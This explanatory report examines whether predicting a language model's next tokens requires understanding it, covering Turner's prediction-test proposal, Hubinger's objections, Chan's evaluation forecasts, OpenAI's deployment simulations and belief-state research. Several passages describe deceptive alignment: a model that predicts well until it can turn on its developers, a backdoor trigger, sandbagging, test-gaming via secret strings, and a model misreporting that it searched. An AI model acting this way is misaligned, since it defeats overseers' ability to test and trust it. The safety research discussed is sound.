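# Whether Predicting a Language Model's Next Tokens Is Enough to Learn the Important Facts About It

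## What does it mean to predict a language model, and what is there to know about one?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a piece of text and computes a probability for every fragment that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers by repeating this computation, one fragment at a time. Developers design the training process that produces the model's abilities. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) states that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms behind those abilities.

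One way to test whether someone understands a language model is to ask them to predict its output. Someone who can say, without running the model, which tokens it will produce and with what probabilities must surely know something about it. It is harder to say whether they must know its abilities, its knowledge, its aims and how it computes, or could know very little about any of these.

### How a model produces text

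The fragments are called tokens, and they can be common words, pieces of rarer words, or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary, which typically has 50,000 to 100,000 entries, according to Krishnamurthy (*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, 2026).

The network contains two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which stay fixed while people use the model. The network computes the activations anew from each text it receives. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, point out that a prompt (the text a user supplies) changes the activations but not the weights, which is why one model can translate a sentence for one user and answer a trivia question for the next.

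The model's last layer produces a vector, usually several thousand numbers long, that represents the text. The network uses this vector to compute a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of them all. These probabilities are the next-token distribution. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with the text "So long and thanks for" and a simplified vocabulary of four words. The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", and softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Only the differences between logits affect the distribution, so adding the same amount to all four would leave the probabilities unchanged.

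The program then picks a token from the distribution. Under greedy decoding, it always takes the most likely one, so the same prompt always yields the same text. More often it samples, picking a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature changes these probabilities: the program divides the logits by the temperature before applying softmax. In the example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. The program adds the chosen token to the text, and the network computes a new distribution for the longer text. After "So long and thanks for all", the word "the" has a probability of 0.77. The process repeats until the model produces a marker that ends the text.

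Because sampling is random, nobody can predict with certainty which text a sampled run will contain. The best possible forecast gives the correct next-token probability distribution. Anyone who has that distribution at one temperature can calculate it for every other, so the temperature setting adds nothing more to learn about the model.

### Predicting text, predicting a model, running a model

Forecasting a language model is different from the model's own task, which is to predict text that people wrote. Humans are bad at that task. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people predict web text one token at a time. They were right on 29% of 18,530 guesses. GPT-3, a model from 2020, scored 56% on the same data, and a model with about a thousandth of its parameters beat every player. Practice hardly helped. The seven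 people who made more than 500 guesses each, about five hours of work, ended with accuracies between 26% and 32%.

Predicting a language model means predicting what it will output, including its mistakes. This report calls that model the target model, and whoever predicts it (a person, a team or another network) the predictor. Given the prompt "The capital of Australia is", a system that is good at predicting text gives Canberra nearly all the probability. But if the target model gives Sydney a probability of 0.3, a good predictor also gives Sydney 0.3.

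Predicting a language model's next-token distribution is in one respect easier than predicting human text, because the distribution can be calculated from the model's weights and the prompt, so a perfect forecast exists. Even an ideal predictor of human text will often be wrong, since a writer can continue a sentence in many ways. In practice, though, forecasting the model's distribution is probably much harder for a person, because the answer is a list of tens of thousands of probabilities. Shlegeris and colleagues did not collect full distributions from people even for ordinary text. To estimate the probabilities people assigned, they had to show them two candidate tokens at a time and ask for the odds, in eleven coarse steps from 1% to 99%. In a prediction test, the predictor forecasts a model's behaviour on prompts it has not been able to run. Such a test would require much more than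 these comparisons if it demanded whole distributions, as a 2023 proposal for testing AI developers did.

Forecasts can also be coarser. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a position paper, argues that anticipating a system's full behaviour is often neither practical nor necessary, and that people should instead predict indicators such as performance and safety. It gives the example of six imaginary self-driving systems that all succeed on 62.5% of trips. For one, you can predict fairly well where it will fail from how winding the road is. For two others, no simple rule works. A passenger who knows the rule about winding roads can make useful forecasts without knowing what the car will do at any given bend.

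In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) built predictors of this coarser sort for reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. The predictor was a network that read one run of the target model and estimated, without running the target again, how likely a rerun was to reach the same answer, or how much deleting part of the prompt would change the answer. To get training data, Levy and colleagues ran the target ten times on each prompt and counted the answers. The trained predictors were more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are far larger and read the same working as ordinary text, and used less than a ten-thousandth of the computation.

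Anyone who has the target model's weights can run the model, or a copy of it, and get the exact distribution for any prompt, but they learn nothing else by doing so. A prediction test therefore has to forbid running the target. The line between predicting the target and running it is not always clear, though. Levy and colleagues started their forecasters from the target's own weights, and the forecasts got worse when they scrambled those weights first, so a good part of the forecasters' success came from using a modified copy of the target. Distillation, which means training one network (the student) to match the outputs of another (the teacher), raises the same difficulty. A student that matches the target well enough can stand in for it, and consulting that student is hard to distinguish from running the target.

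### How to score a forecast

Suppose the target model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a predictor forecasts 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The crudest score is top-token accuracy, the share of prompts on which the forecast and the target give the same token the highest probability. This forecast counts as correct, but so would a forecast of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which describes the target much worse.

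Cross-entropy takes the whole distribution into account. It multiplies the target's probability for each possible next token by the natural logarithm of the forecast's probability, adds up the results and flips the sign. The 0.6 forecast scores 0.829 nats. Lower is better, but even a perfect forecast would score 0.802 rather than zero, because the target's own distribution is spread out. This minimum is called the target's entropy.

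KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is what remains after subtracting that floor. Written out directly, with p for the target's probabilities and q for the forecast's, it is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all tokens:

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.108 − 0.081 + 0 = 0.027 nats

| | Probabilities | Top token right? | Cross-entropy (nats) | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
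| Target model | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | – | 0.802 | 0 |
| First forecast | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | Yes | 0.829 | 0.027 |
| Second forecast | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | Yes | 1.003 | 0.201 |

0.027 nats means that, on geometric average, the forecast gives tokens drawn from the target about 97% of the probability that the target gave them. For the second forecast, the figure is about 82%.

The order of target and forecast matters in testing because KL divergence isn't symmetric. Swapping them in the first case gives 0.029. The divergence is also infinite if the forecast gives zero probability to a token the target might produce, so a predictor can't leave out rare tokens.

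Human text provides only the token that the writer used, not a full distribution to compare against. Cross-entropy then reduces to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token, and Jurafsky and Martin describe how training adjusts the weights to lower the average of this number. An examiner who tests forecasts of a target model can compare them against a full distribution, since running the target reveals all of its probabilities. The examiner still has to choose the misprediction tolerance, which is the average error that a predictor may make and still pass.

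### The facts that people want

People mostly want to know what a language model will do on inputs nobody has tried, and few care about next-token probabilities for their own sake. Sharkey and colleagues argue that a finite set of behavioural tests cannot show this, since some behaviour may appear only in circumstances the testers did not foresee. One example is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model act differently.

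A model's capabilities are a separate matter, because a model can be capable of more than its behaviour shows. Sharkey and colleagues list "sandbagging", intentional underperformance on a test, among the behaviours that studying inputs and outputs alone may miss. People also want to find out what a model has learned, sometimes so that they can learn it too. A network that predicts the shapes of proteins better than any tool designed by hand presumably represents something about proteins that biologists haven't worked out.

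Another thing to know about a model is what its goals are. Talk of goals makes some researchers uneasy, and Sharkey and colleagues offer a more technical paraphrase, "the internal mechanisms that determine their action plans and actions". A goal would carry over from one situation to another, so knowing it would help predict what the model does in situations that look nothing like the tests.

Another fact to learn about a model is the mechanism that produces its outputs. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that had learned modular addition (adding as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2). The network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal up into waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person would. Researchers understood this only in retrospect. They often study mechanisms through intervention, which means changing a model's internal values while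 it runs to see how the output changes. In activation steering, for instance, they add a fixed vector to the activations and check whether the text shifts towards some concept.

Last, people want to know how further training would change a model. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and the studies that Sharkey and colleagues review suggest that this training makes fairly shallow changes, which a little more training can undo. A developer about to release a model's weights to the public would want to know how much training it would take to undo them.

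These facts differ greatly in how closely they relate to the next-token distribution. How a model responds to an untried prompt is a fact about its outputs. Its abilities are also facts about its outputs, but under the best prompt anyone could find. Its mechanism is the computation that produces the outputs, and the effect of further training depends on weights that we may not be able to infer from its current outputs.

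### Two senses of "sufficient"

A complete table would list every possible prompt with the target model's exact next-token distribution. In the logical sense, prediction is sufficient for a fact if no two models with the same table could differ on it. The table determines many facts, including the probability of any whole answer, which can be found by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens.

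The table of a model's outputs does not determine everything inside the network. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) describes a model as two sets of vectors, one for texts and one for tokens. Multiplying a text's vector and a token's vector entry by entry and adding up the results gives the token's logit. Doubling every number in the text vectors and halving every number in the token vectors changes the vectors but leaves every logit, and so the table, the same. This difference is rather harmless, and the paper also contains a proof that under suitable conditions certain properties of the vectors hold either in all models with the same table or in none. Some internal facts can therefore be inferred from the outputs.

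In the practical sense, prediction is sufficient for a fact if anyone able to predict the model's outputs would have learned that fact while learning to predict them. Whether they would depends on how predictors become accurate. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach other practical goals, and they call accurate prediction in new situations "difficult (arguably impossible)" without understanding the internals. If it were impossible, a series of accurate forecasts in new situations would be strong evidence of understanding. But Levy and colleagues trained forecasters without anyone having to explain the target model, which is evidence against impossibility, at least for coarse forecasts.

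Researchers who study explanations of AI systems link prediction and knowledge through a measure called simulatability, which is how well someone can predict a model's outputs when given an explanation of it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses it to judge how useful the explanations are. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) separates forward simulation, which is predicting the output for a given input, from counterfactual simulation, which is seeing one input with its output and explanation and then predicting the output when the input changes. The paper also warns that a language model used as the predictor can bypass the explanation, in which case a good score is little evidence that the explanation was good.

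Prediction can be enough in the logical sense without being enough in the practical sense, and vice versa. The complete table determines whether any prompt would get working instructions for a weapon out of the model, but a predictor who could fill in any row on request might never have thought to look at the row that matters. The clock-arithmetic network's answers don't determine its method, since a network that carried digits could give the same ones. A researcher who predicted its answers by taking the network apart would still know about the Fourier transforms, while a schoolchild could predict every correct answer, though not the exact probabilities, just by knowing how to add.

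## What was the proposal to test developers by prediction, and why was it disputed?

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner proposed that governments should make developers predict their own models' outputs. Developers may say that they know what goals a model has and that it is safe, but outsiders have little way to check. Turner suggested giving developers a prompt such as "In the year 2042, humans finally" and asking them to predict the model's next-token distribution. They might answer that "unlocked" has a probability of 0.04, "achieved" 0.015, and so on. Turner thought that if their predictions were about right for hundreds of varied prompts, this would be great evidence that they knew what they were doing.

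### The rules of the test

A government would supply new prompts for each attempt so that developers couldn't work out the answers beforehand. The developers would forecast the next-token distribution for each prompt without running the target model. Examiners would compare the forecasts with the model's actual log-probabilities, average the errors over all the prompts, and check whether the average was within a fixed limit.

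Turner didn't specify the tolerance, and he left some of the scoring open. Examiners might grade only the most likely tokens. They might also give extra weight to the most important prompts, such as those that show how the model responds when someone tries to turn it into an agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own).

Developers could use other AI systems to help, but only ones whose outputs they could already predict to the same standard. Without this rule, they could train a second model to imitate the target model and submit its outputs as their predictions.

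One reader pointed out that developers who correctly predicted that their model would cause harm would pass the test, and Turner agreed. He meant the test to show only that a model was predictable, not that it was safe, and he wanted to combine it with other tests, licensing and limits on computing power. He also suggested that developers might have to pass at regular points during training before continuing, so that they wouldn't train a giant dangerous model without realising it.

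Turner argued that developers who could work out a model's outputs themselves would still need the model. They would work painstakingly through a few hundred predictions to get permission to run it millions of times, and their predictions would only be approximate. He added that the prompts wouldn't require them to predict the huge number of facts the model had memorised. His answer is reasonable, but it means developers could pass the test while knowing little about what the model has memorised.

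### What Turner hoped for, and what it would cost

The main benefit Turner claimed was that developers would probably have to truly understand a model to predict it in such detail. If people could do this for GPT-4, he thought, they might be ready to use GPT-4 to help them understand GPT-5.

The other benefits were mostly about incentives. AI companies would profit from research into how models work, because it would help them make better predictions and so get their products approved. They would also have a reason to build more predictable models, since less predictable ones would be harder to get approved. A side effect is that they would favour models with smaller vocabularies, which have fewer probabilities to forecast. If a company asked for quick approval because it had only slightly modified an existing model, regulators could use the test to check that claim, since developers who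 understood the change should still be able to predict the result. Regulators could also use the test without first agreeing on how AI is likely to go wrong.

The test is extremely strict, which is its obvious drawback. Turner thought researchers probably couldn't pass it without serious effort even for solu-2l, a research model with two layers and 6.3 million parameters. They would first have to solve the problem of superposition, in which a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts overlap. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, is almost 28,000 times as large as solu-2l.

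Turner also doubted that a deep qualitative understanding of a model would be enough to pass. If he was right, failing the test would be weak evidence that developers didn't understand their model. His first reaction to the idea that nobody could train new frontier models for a long time was "Good", but he accepted that the delay might be too long and said this was one reason he wasn't lobbying for the test as it stood. Regulators could start with a loose tolerance and tighten it over time. He also considered asking developers to predict only which algorithm a model would write in a coding task, but thought this would be much too easy.

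Several readers thought the proposal amounted to a ban. One asked whether anyone could pass the test even for an obviously safe model, such as a new version of the small open model Llama 7B. Another said no government official would hold back a major industry without a clear link between token forecasts and the safety of citizens. Turner agreed that the link was unclear and said part of his purpose was to explore how predicting a model's outputs relates to understanding the important facts about it.

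### Relevant, but probably not sufficient

Turner thought prediction was quite relevant to those facts but probably didn't require developers to learn all of them. His hunch was that it should require them to learn many, because to predict a territory, "you have to learn a map which abstracts the pieces of that territory". Nobody can memorise a model's response to every possible prompt, so a successful predictor must have found patterns that hold across prompts, and those patterns are facts about the model.

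He expected prediction to be insufficient mainly in two cases. If the tolerance is too high, developers can pass with crude forecasts that require little knowledge of the model. If the prompts are too similar, developers can pass by learning how the model behaves in one narrow area.

His third worry, which he thought relatively unlikely to come true, was that a company might understand how important parts of its model work but fail to see the consequences. The model might then become dangerous or hostile only while generating a longer text, whereas each of Turner's test questions covers a single token.

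### Hubinger's objections

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, had already considered prediction tests in a 2023 post, "Towards understanding-based safety evaluations". He worried that a model might be trying to deceive whoever tests it, so good behaviour during testing would prove little. He therefore wanted to test whether developers understand what kind of model they have and why they got it. He thought the test should accept any method of reaching that understanding and become stricter as models become more capable. Hubinger admitted that nobody knew how developers could demonstrate such understanding.

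One candidate test was to have developers predict their model's behavior. Hubinger saw its appeal, because people ultimately want to predict how a model will behave in new situations, such as whether it will turn against them once it has the chance. But he saw no reason why success at predicting the cases examiners can test should carry over to the cases that matter, which examiners may be unable to test directly. He called this an RSA-2048-style problem. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number whose prime factors nobody knows. If a model misbehaved only after seeing those factors, no examiner could write a prompt that would reveal the misbehavior.

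He also thought that developers could make good predictions without the relevant understanding. He wrote that the best way to predict today's models in general was probably to study web text and practise guessing the next token. Developers could also train a similar model and see what it does, but that would teach them nothing about why either model does it.

When Turner published his proposal, Hubinger repeated these objections in the comments, and Turner disagreed with most of them. He accepted that the statistics of web text would help developers predict to some extent, but thought that to get their error below a certain level, they would have to start understanding the model itself. He argued that they couldn't predict precisely over a range of prompts without modeling the relevant circuits, the parts of the network that together carry out a piece of the computation. They might do this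 only implicitly, but he expected them to recover an important part of the model's "pseudocode".

His rule about helpers already excluded training a similar model, unless developers could predict that model too. He admitted that the rule had a gap, because people can understand each of several systems without understanding what they do in combination. Developers would therefore have to predict the output of the whole combination. He didn't find it plausible that training would produce a model with the RSA-2048 trigger. He agreed that there could be bad models that the test would miss, but it wasn't obvious to him that they were realistic.

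Hubinger answered with a thought experiment about a superintelligent model that has some arbitrary goal and predicts web text during training only because doing so serves that goal. Developers can forecast its outputs by treating it as a perfect predictor of web text and ignoring everything else about it, so their score on the test depends on how well they predict web text themselves. Their forecasts will stay accurate until the model sees a good opportunity to act against the developers, and then it will do something they did not expect.

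Turner replied that he had a more gradual process in mind. Developers would make predictions throughout training, and would get permission to train larger models only after predicting the previous ones, so they would never start with a finished superintelligence. He also doubted that real models predict web text as exactly as the model in the example. He suspected that even a pretending model's precise logits would reveal something about its internal structure, though he was very unsure how much.

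Hubinger's example shows that passing the test can't guarantee safety. If an honest model and a deceptive one have the same next-token distribution on every prompt the examiners can write, the same forecasts will get the same score for both, so the examiners can't use the score to tell which model they have. Testing during training helps only if the deception, as it develops, changes the model's outputs on the test prompts. But the example doesn't refute Turner's weaker claim that people would learn a lot about an ordinary model in learning to predict it very precisely. Hubinger thought that claim was false, and neither of them had experiments to settle it.

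Turner conceded more than Hubinger did. He agreed that passing the test wasn't enough to call a model safe unless there was a strong reason to think the dangerous cases were unrealistic. He also accepted that many different algorithms could produce a given set of logits within the tolerance, so predicting 200 distributions might not identify which one the model uses. He suggested that developers could also predict a model's outputs after edits to its activations, because web statistics wouldn't be enough for that.

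Hubinger said it was fine for Turner to guess that the bad models the test would miss were unrealistic, but that a guess wasn't enough to certify a model as safe. In comments on his own post, he added that a test of understanding should give worst-case guarantees, and that an average over a narrow set of inputs would repeat the weakness of behavioural tests. This objection applies directly to Turner's scoring, because developers whose forecast is badly wrong on one prompt out of 300 could still have an acceptable average. Hubinger tentatively suggested alternatives, such as asking developers to remove a particular behaviour from a model only by deleting some of its training data, or requiring them to explain exactly why each past failure had happened.

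### Gaming the test

Other readers pointed out that developers could tune a model to be predictable on the test and nowhere else. They could train it to give very simple responses unless the prompt contains a secret string, which the government wouldn't have. The reader who suggested this compared it to the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions during tests. Turner said this objection concerned him. Using new prompts for each attempt wouldn't stop developers from doing this, because they only need to know that none of the prompts will contain the string.

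Developers could also change the model's general behaviour by rewarding it during training for following simple statistics about which word tends to come after which. They could then use a table of those statistics to make forecasts just good enough to pass. Turner thought this would damage the model's performance too much to be worth doing. That seems right if the test allows little error, but a more lenient test would require less damage. One reader expected developers who could almost pass to be the most tempted, and noted that many worries about AI concern unexpected behaviour on inputs unlike those in the test.

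Another suggestion was to exploit the rule about helpers by chaining together helpers that each perform one step of the network's computation. The computation consists of many simple steps, such as multiplying by a table of weights or replacing negative numbers with zero, and anyone who has memorised the weights can predict each one. The chain would follow the rule as Turner first wrote it, but using the chain would be the same as running the model. Turner proposed in his exchange with Hubinger that developers be required to predict the output of the whole chain, which would close this loophole.

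### Turner's two changes of view

Turner first presented his test as a sufficient condition for deploying powerful language models, but he withdrew that claim on 26 June 2023. He now thought governments should probably ban powerful models indefinitely, and strongly consider prediction tests as one tool among several. He also stopped endorsing an argument that the test was better than simply imposing a 30-year cap on the computing power used for training. That argument assumed a model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe once its developers had passed every prediction task and judged it safe.

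On 26 March 2024 Turner withdrew his endorsement of the whole proposal for a different reason. He had realised that he didn't believe deceptive alignment would arise from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. In deceptive alignment, as in Hubinger's example, a model has a goal of its own and behaves well in training because this helps it reach that goal later. Turner therefore no longer thought that pretraining very large language models was inherently dangerous, and he saw much less need for such a strict test. His reason has no bearing on whether accurate prediction requires understanding, and he did not retract what he had said about that.

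### Predicting test results instead of tokens

In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (2024), Alan Chan of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, proposed a test that people might realistically pass. In this test, predictors forecast the results of evaluations, which measure what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it gives useful instructions for building weapons. Chan credited Hubinger's post with discussing the idea earlier, although Hubinger had raised it mainly to explain why he thought it inadequate.

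Chan described how a regulator might run the test before licensing a high-risk model. The developer submits the model along with the results of its own evaluations. The regulator writes new evaluations of the same kind, with a wider variety of inputs, and puts the developer in a monitored setting where it can't run them. The regulator then describes each new evaluation in detail and asks the developer to predict, yes or no, whether the model will succeed at the task. Someone then runs the evaluations, and the regulator compares the results with the predictions. If the developer does little better than chance, the regulator can ask for more evaluations, require closer monitoring after release, or block the release until the developer's predictions improve.

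Chan put chance accuracy on yes-or-no questions at about 50%, which is often too low a baseline. If a model succeeds at nine tasks out of ten, a developer who always predicts success will be right 90% of the time. Chan also suggested a better standard, under which the developer would have to beat a control group of people who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size and how much computation went into training it.

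Even that group might be hard to beat if it could also see other models' results. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers hid half of the known benchmark scores for each of 84 models and estimated them from the rest. For the median model, the typical estimate was off by 7.6%. A developer could make fairly accurate forecasts of overall scores from a table of other scores, without knowing how its model works. Forecasting success on individual tasks is a different problem, which the research benchmark *PredictaBoard* (2025) tests by pairing language models with predictors that must forecast which questions a model will get right, without using the model's answers.

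Regulators would also have to decide whether to penalize some mistakes more than others. Underestimating a dangerous ability may do more harm than overestimating it, but Chan noted that heavier penalties for underestimates would encourage developers to exaggerate. Regulators could look for developers who consistently overestimate, or grade the reasoning behind forecasts as well as their accuracy. I think grading the reasoning is closer to the real aim, because it lets an examiner see whether a correct forecast came from knowledge of the model.

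Chan acknowledged that the benefits were uncertain. A developer who doubts that its evaluations reflect real use could run more of them, and if the model still looks safe, it may not matter that some results were surprising. Everyone might also be equally bad at these predictions, which would make testing each developer pointless. Nobody knew how feasible it was to predict evaluation results without running the model, or how much to restrict what predictors know and do. Chan suggested that developers start with low-stakes trials of their own.

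### What developers and regulators have done since

As of December 2026, there is no public record of a developer or regulator using Turner's test, or of a regulator using Chan's, but related ideas have appeared in recommendations for researchers. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends that evaluators register the performance they expect before they run an evaluation. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that claims about a model's internal workings should be good enough to predict, before the model's release, which inputs will cause trouble. This proposal uses predictions to test explanations, whereas Turner wanted to infer from good predictions that developers had an explanation.

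The closest thing to a prediction test at a major developer is a method that OpenAI uses to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) cites Chan's post for the idea that predicting a model's behaviour before deployment is a natural benchmark for understanding it. But the method breaks the main rule of both tests, because the researchers run the new model. They take real conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove the earlier model's last reply, and have the new model write a replacement. Another model then checks the replacements for misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies becomes the forecast.

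On 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 was released, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts of how often it would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They revised the forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast across several models was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000 replies, for example, a forecast off by that factor would be 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000.

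The team had also predicted that their forecasts for GPT-5.4 would beat the simple assumption that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The forecasts were more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no more accurate on average. Where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts had the smaller error in 8 of 11 cases. The overall result is a warning for anyone designing a test like Chan's, since predictors can score well just by assuming that a new model will behave like the old one.

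The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real product. When they compared simulations that differed only in which model's conversations they replayed, the worst forecast was off by a factor of about 2.5. So the accuracy of these forecasts depends largely on how realistic the simulation is, and a team could improve it a great deal without learning more about how the model works.

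OpenAI uses the method in its safety reviews alongside other checks, and doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million. Developers could therefore run a model a million times without discovering that it would misbehave when a rare opportunity arose, as in Hubinger's thought experiment.

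## Must an accurate predictor have an internal map of what it predicts?

Turner suspected that predicting a territory requires a map of it. A more careful version of the argument begins with the number of possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens, so a predictor has to treat many of them alike. If it treats two prompts alike and the target model continues them differently, at least one forecast will be wrong. A predictor that is accurate everywhere must therefore group prompts the same way the target's behaviour does, and those groups are a map of the target.

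Physicists proved a theorem much like this in the 1990s. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks to predict simple things, such as board games and taxi rides, and looked for maps inside them. Here the network is the predictor, and the game or city stands in for the target model.

### Causal states

*Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) studies sources that produce an endless sequence of symbols. A predictor sees the symbols so far, called the past, and forecasts the rest. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give every possible future the same probability. One way to find the causal states is to group pasts that give the same probabilities for the next symbol, then split any group whose members give different probabilities for the next two symbols, then the next three, and so on.

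Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that someone who knows only the current causal state can predict as well as someone who remembers the entire past, and that any predictor that does equally well must distinguish the causal states. Suppose that a 1 always follows one past, that a 0 and a 1 are equally likely after another, and that the two pasts are equally common. A predictor that distinguishes these pasts has no uncertainty after the first and one bit after the second, which averages to half a bit (a bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, or 0.69 nats). A predictor that doesn't distinguish them must give a 1 the probability 0.75 every time, which leaves it with 0.81 bits. Failing to distinguish causal states always increases the average uncertainty in this way. Among the predictors that do as well as possible, one that tracks only the causal states needs the least memory, and it is essentially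 the only one that needs so little.

However, a predictor can satisfy this theorem without having much of a map. It must distinguish pasts that belong to different causal states, but it may also distinguish pasts that belong to the same one, so a predictor that stores the whole past qualifies. You could work out the causal state from what it has stored, but it may never have grouped any two pasts together. Accuracy doesn't require that grouping, and a predictor is forced to do it only when it is short of memory.

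### A rule that a good predictor can miss

The theorem also assumes perfect prediction, and relaxing that assumption slightly changes the result completely. The standard example is the even process, a source with two states, A and B. In state A, it is equally likely to produce a 0 and stay in A or to produce a 1 and move to B. In state B, it always produces a 1 and returns to A. A typical stretch is 0110011110, where every run of ones has even length.

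An observer sees the symbols but not the states. According to *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014), the source has two causal states, which correspond to A and B. It is in A if the past ends in an even number of ones (none counts as even) and in B if it ends in an odd number. Perfect prediction therefore requires tracking whether the number of ones since the last 0 is even or odd. A single switch that flips at every 1 and resets at every 0 can do this. The next symbol is a coin toss in A and certain in B, and the source spends two-thirds of its time in A, so even a perfect predictor has 2/3 of a bit of uncertainty per symbol, which is the source's entropy rate.

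Another predictor has no switch, only a table that lists the correct next-symbol probabilities for each of the 28,656 strings of 20 symbols the source can produce. If there is a 0 anywhere in the last 20 symbols, the table predicts as well as possible, because the string shows how many ones have followed the last 0. The table falls short only after 20 ones in a row, which requires the source to choose a 1 over a 0 ten times running and has a chance of 1 in 1,024. The source is then in A with probability 2/3 and in B with probability 1/3, so the table gives another 1 a probability of 2/3. Its uncertainty is 0.918 bits, compared with an average of 0.667 for a predictor that has kept track of parity. The table loses 0.252 bits once in every 1,024 symbols on average, or about 0.00025 bits per symbol, which is less than 0.04% of the entropy rate.

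The measurements in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* imply that lengthening the table would halve the loss with about every two symbols added, but no finite table would bring it to zero. So a predictor needs the map (here, one switch) only if its predictions must be exact.

Nothing in the table connects its rows, even though they fit the rule that a 1 is certain after one, three or five ones and has a 50% chance after two, four or six. The table therefore gives the wrong probabilities as soon as a run is longer than its memory. A person who compiled it by hand would probably notice the pattern and start using the switch, but they would have learned the rule because people look for patterns, not because their forecasts required it.

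### Belief states inside transformers

Even an ideal observer often can't tell which state a source is in and can only give each state a probability. This set of probabilities is called a belief state. Someone who starts watching the even process midway should give state A a probability of 2/3. If the first symbol is a 1, this drops to 1/2, and another 1 brings it back to 2/3. The probability keeps alternating between these two values until a 0 appears, when the source must be in A.

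Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for belief states in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol from a source called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols. You can draw an ideal observer's beliefs about the three states as points in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. For Mess3, the points form a fractal. Shai and colleagues recorded the 64 activations in the network's last layer for every input and used linear regression to estimate the ideal belief from them. The estimates reproduced the fractal, even when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and checked it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the estimates all fell at the centre of the triangle,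 so the regression could not have produced the fractal from just any activations.

Another experiment tested whether the network kept more information than it needed to predict the next symbol. The source repeatedly produced two random bits, then a third that was 1 if the two differed and 0 otherwise. An ideal observer moves among 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next symbol but different forecasts for later ones. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the network's representations of these states. They closely matched the distances between the ideal beliefs (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but poorly matched the distances between next-symbol forecasts (0.31). The network had kept information about later symbols, though it was trained only to predict the next one. This is probably because a detail that doesn't affect the next symbol can affect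 a later one, and the network will need that detail to predict the later symbol correctly.

These results are good evidence for the map argument, but the sources were tiny, with three to five hidden states, and the networks were close to optimal. Shai and colleagues left open what happens to the map when prediction is worse. They showed that the beliefs were present but didn't test how the network updates them. Exact prediction also doesn't force a network to store beliefs in a form that linear regression can read. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the random-bits source perfectly without storing beliefs that way.

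An ideal observer updates its beliefs one symbol at a time, whereas a transformer's attention mechanism, which lets it look back at earlier tokens, processes many positions in parallel. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) derives how far this difference should make a transformer trained on Mess3 deviate from the ideal, and the trained networks deviated as expected. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), Teoh, Tomar and colleagues point out that a transformer doesn't need to summarise the past at every step, because it can always look back at the text. Next-token training therefore doesn't guarantee a belief state in its last layer. This fits the random-bits experiment, where the beliefs were missing from the last layer and appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations of all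 the layers.

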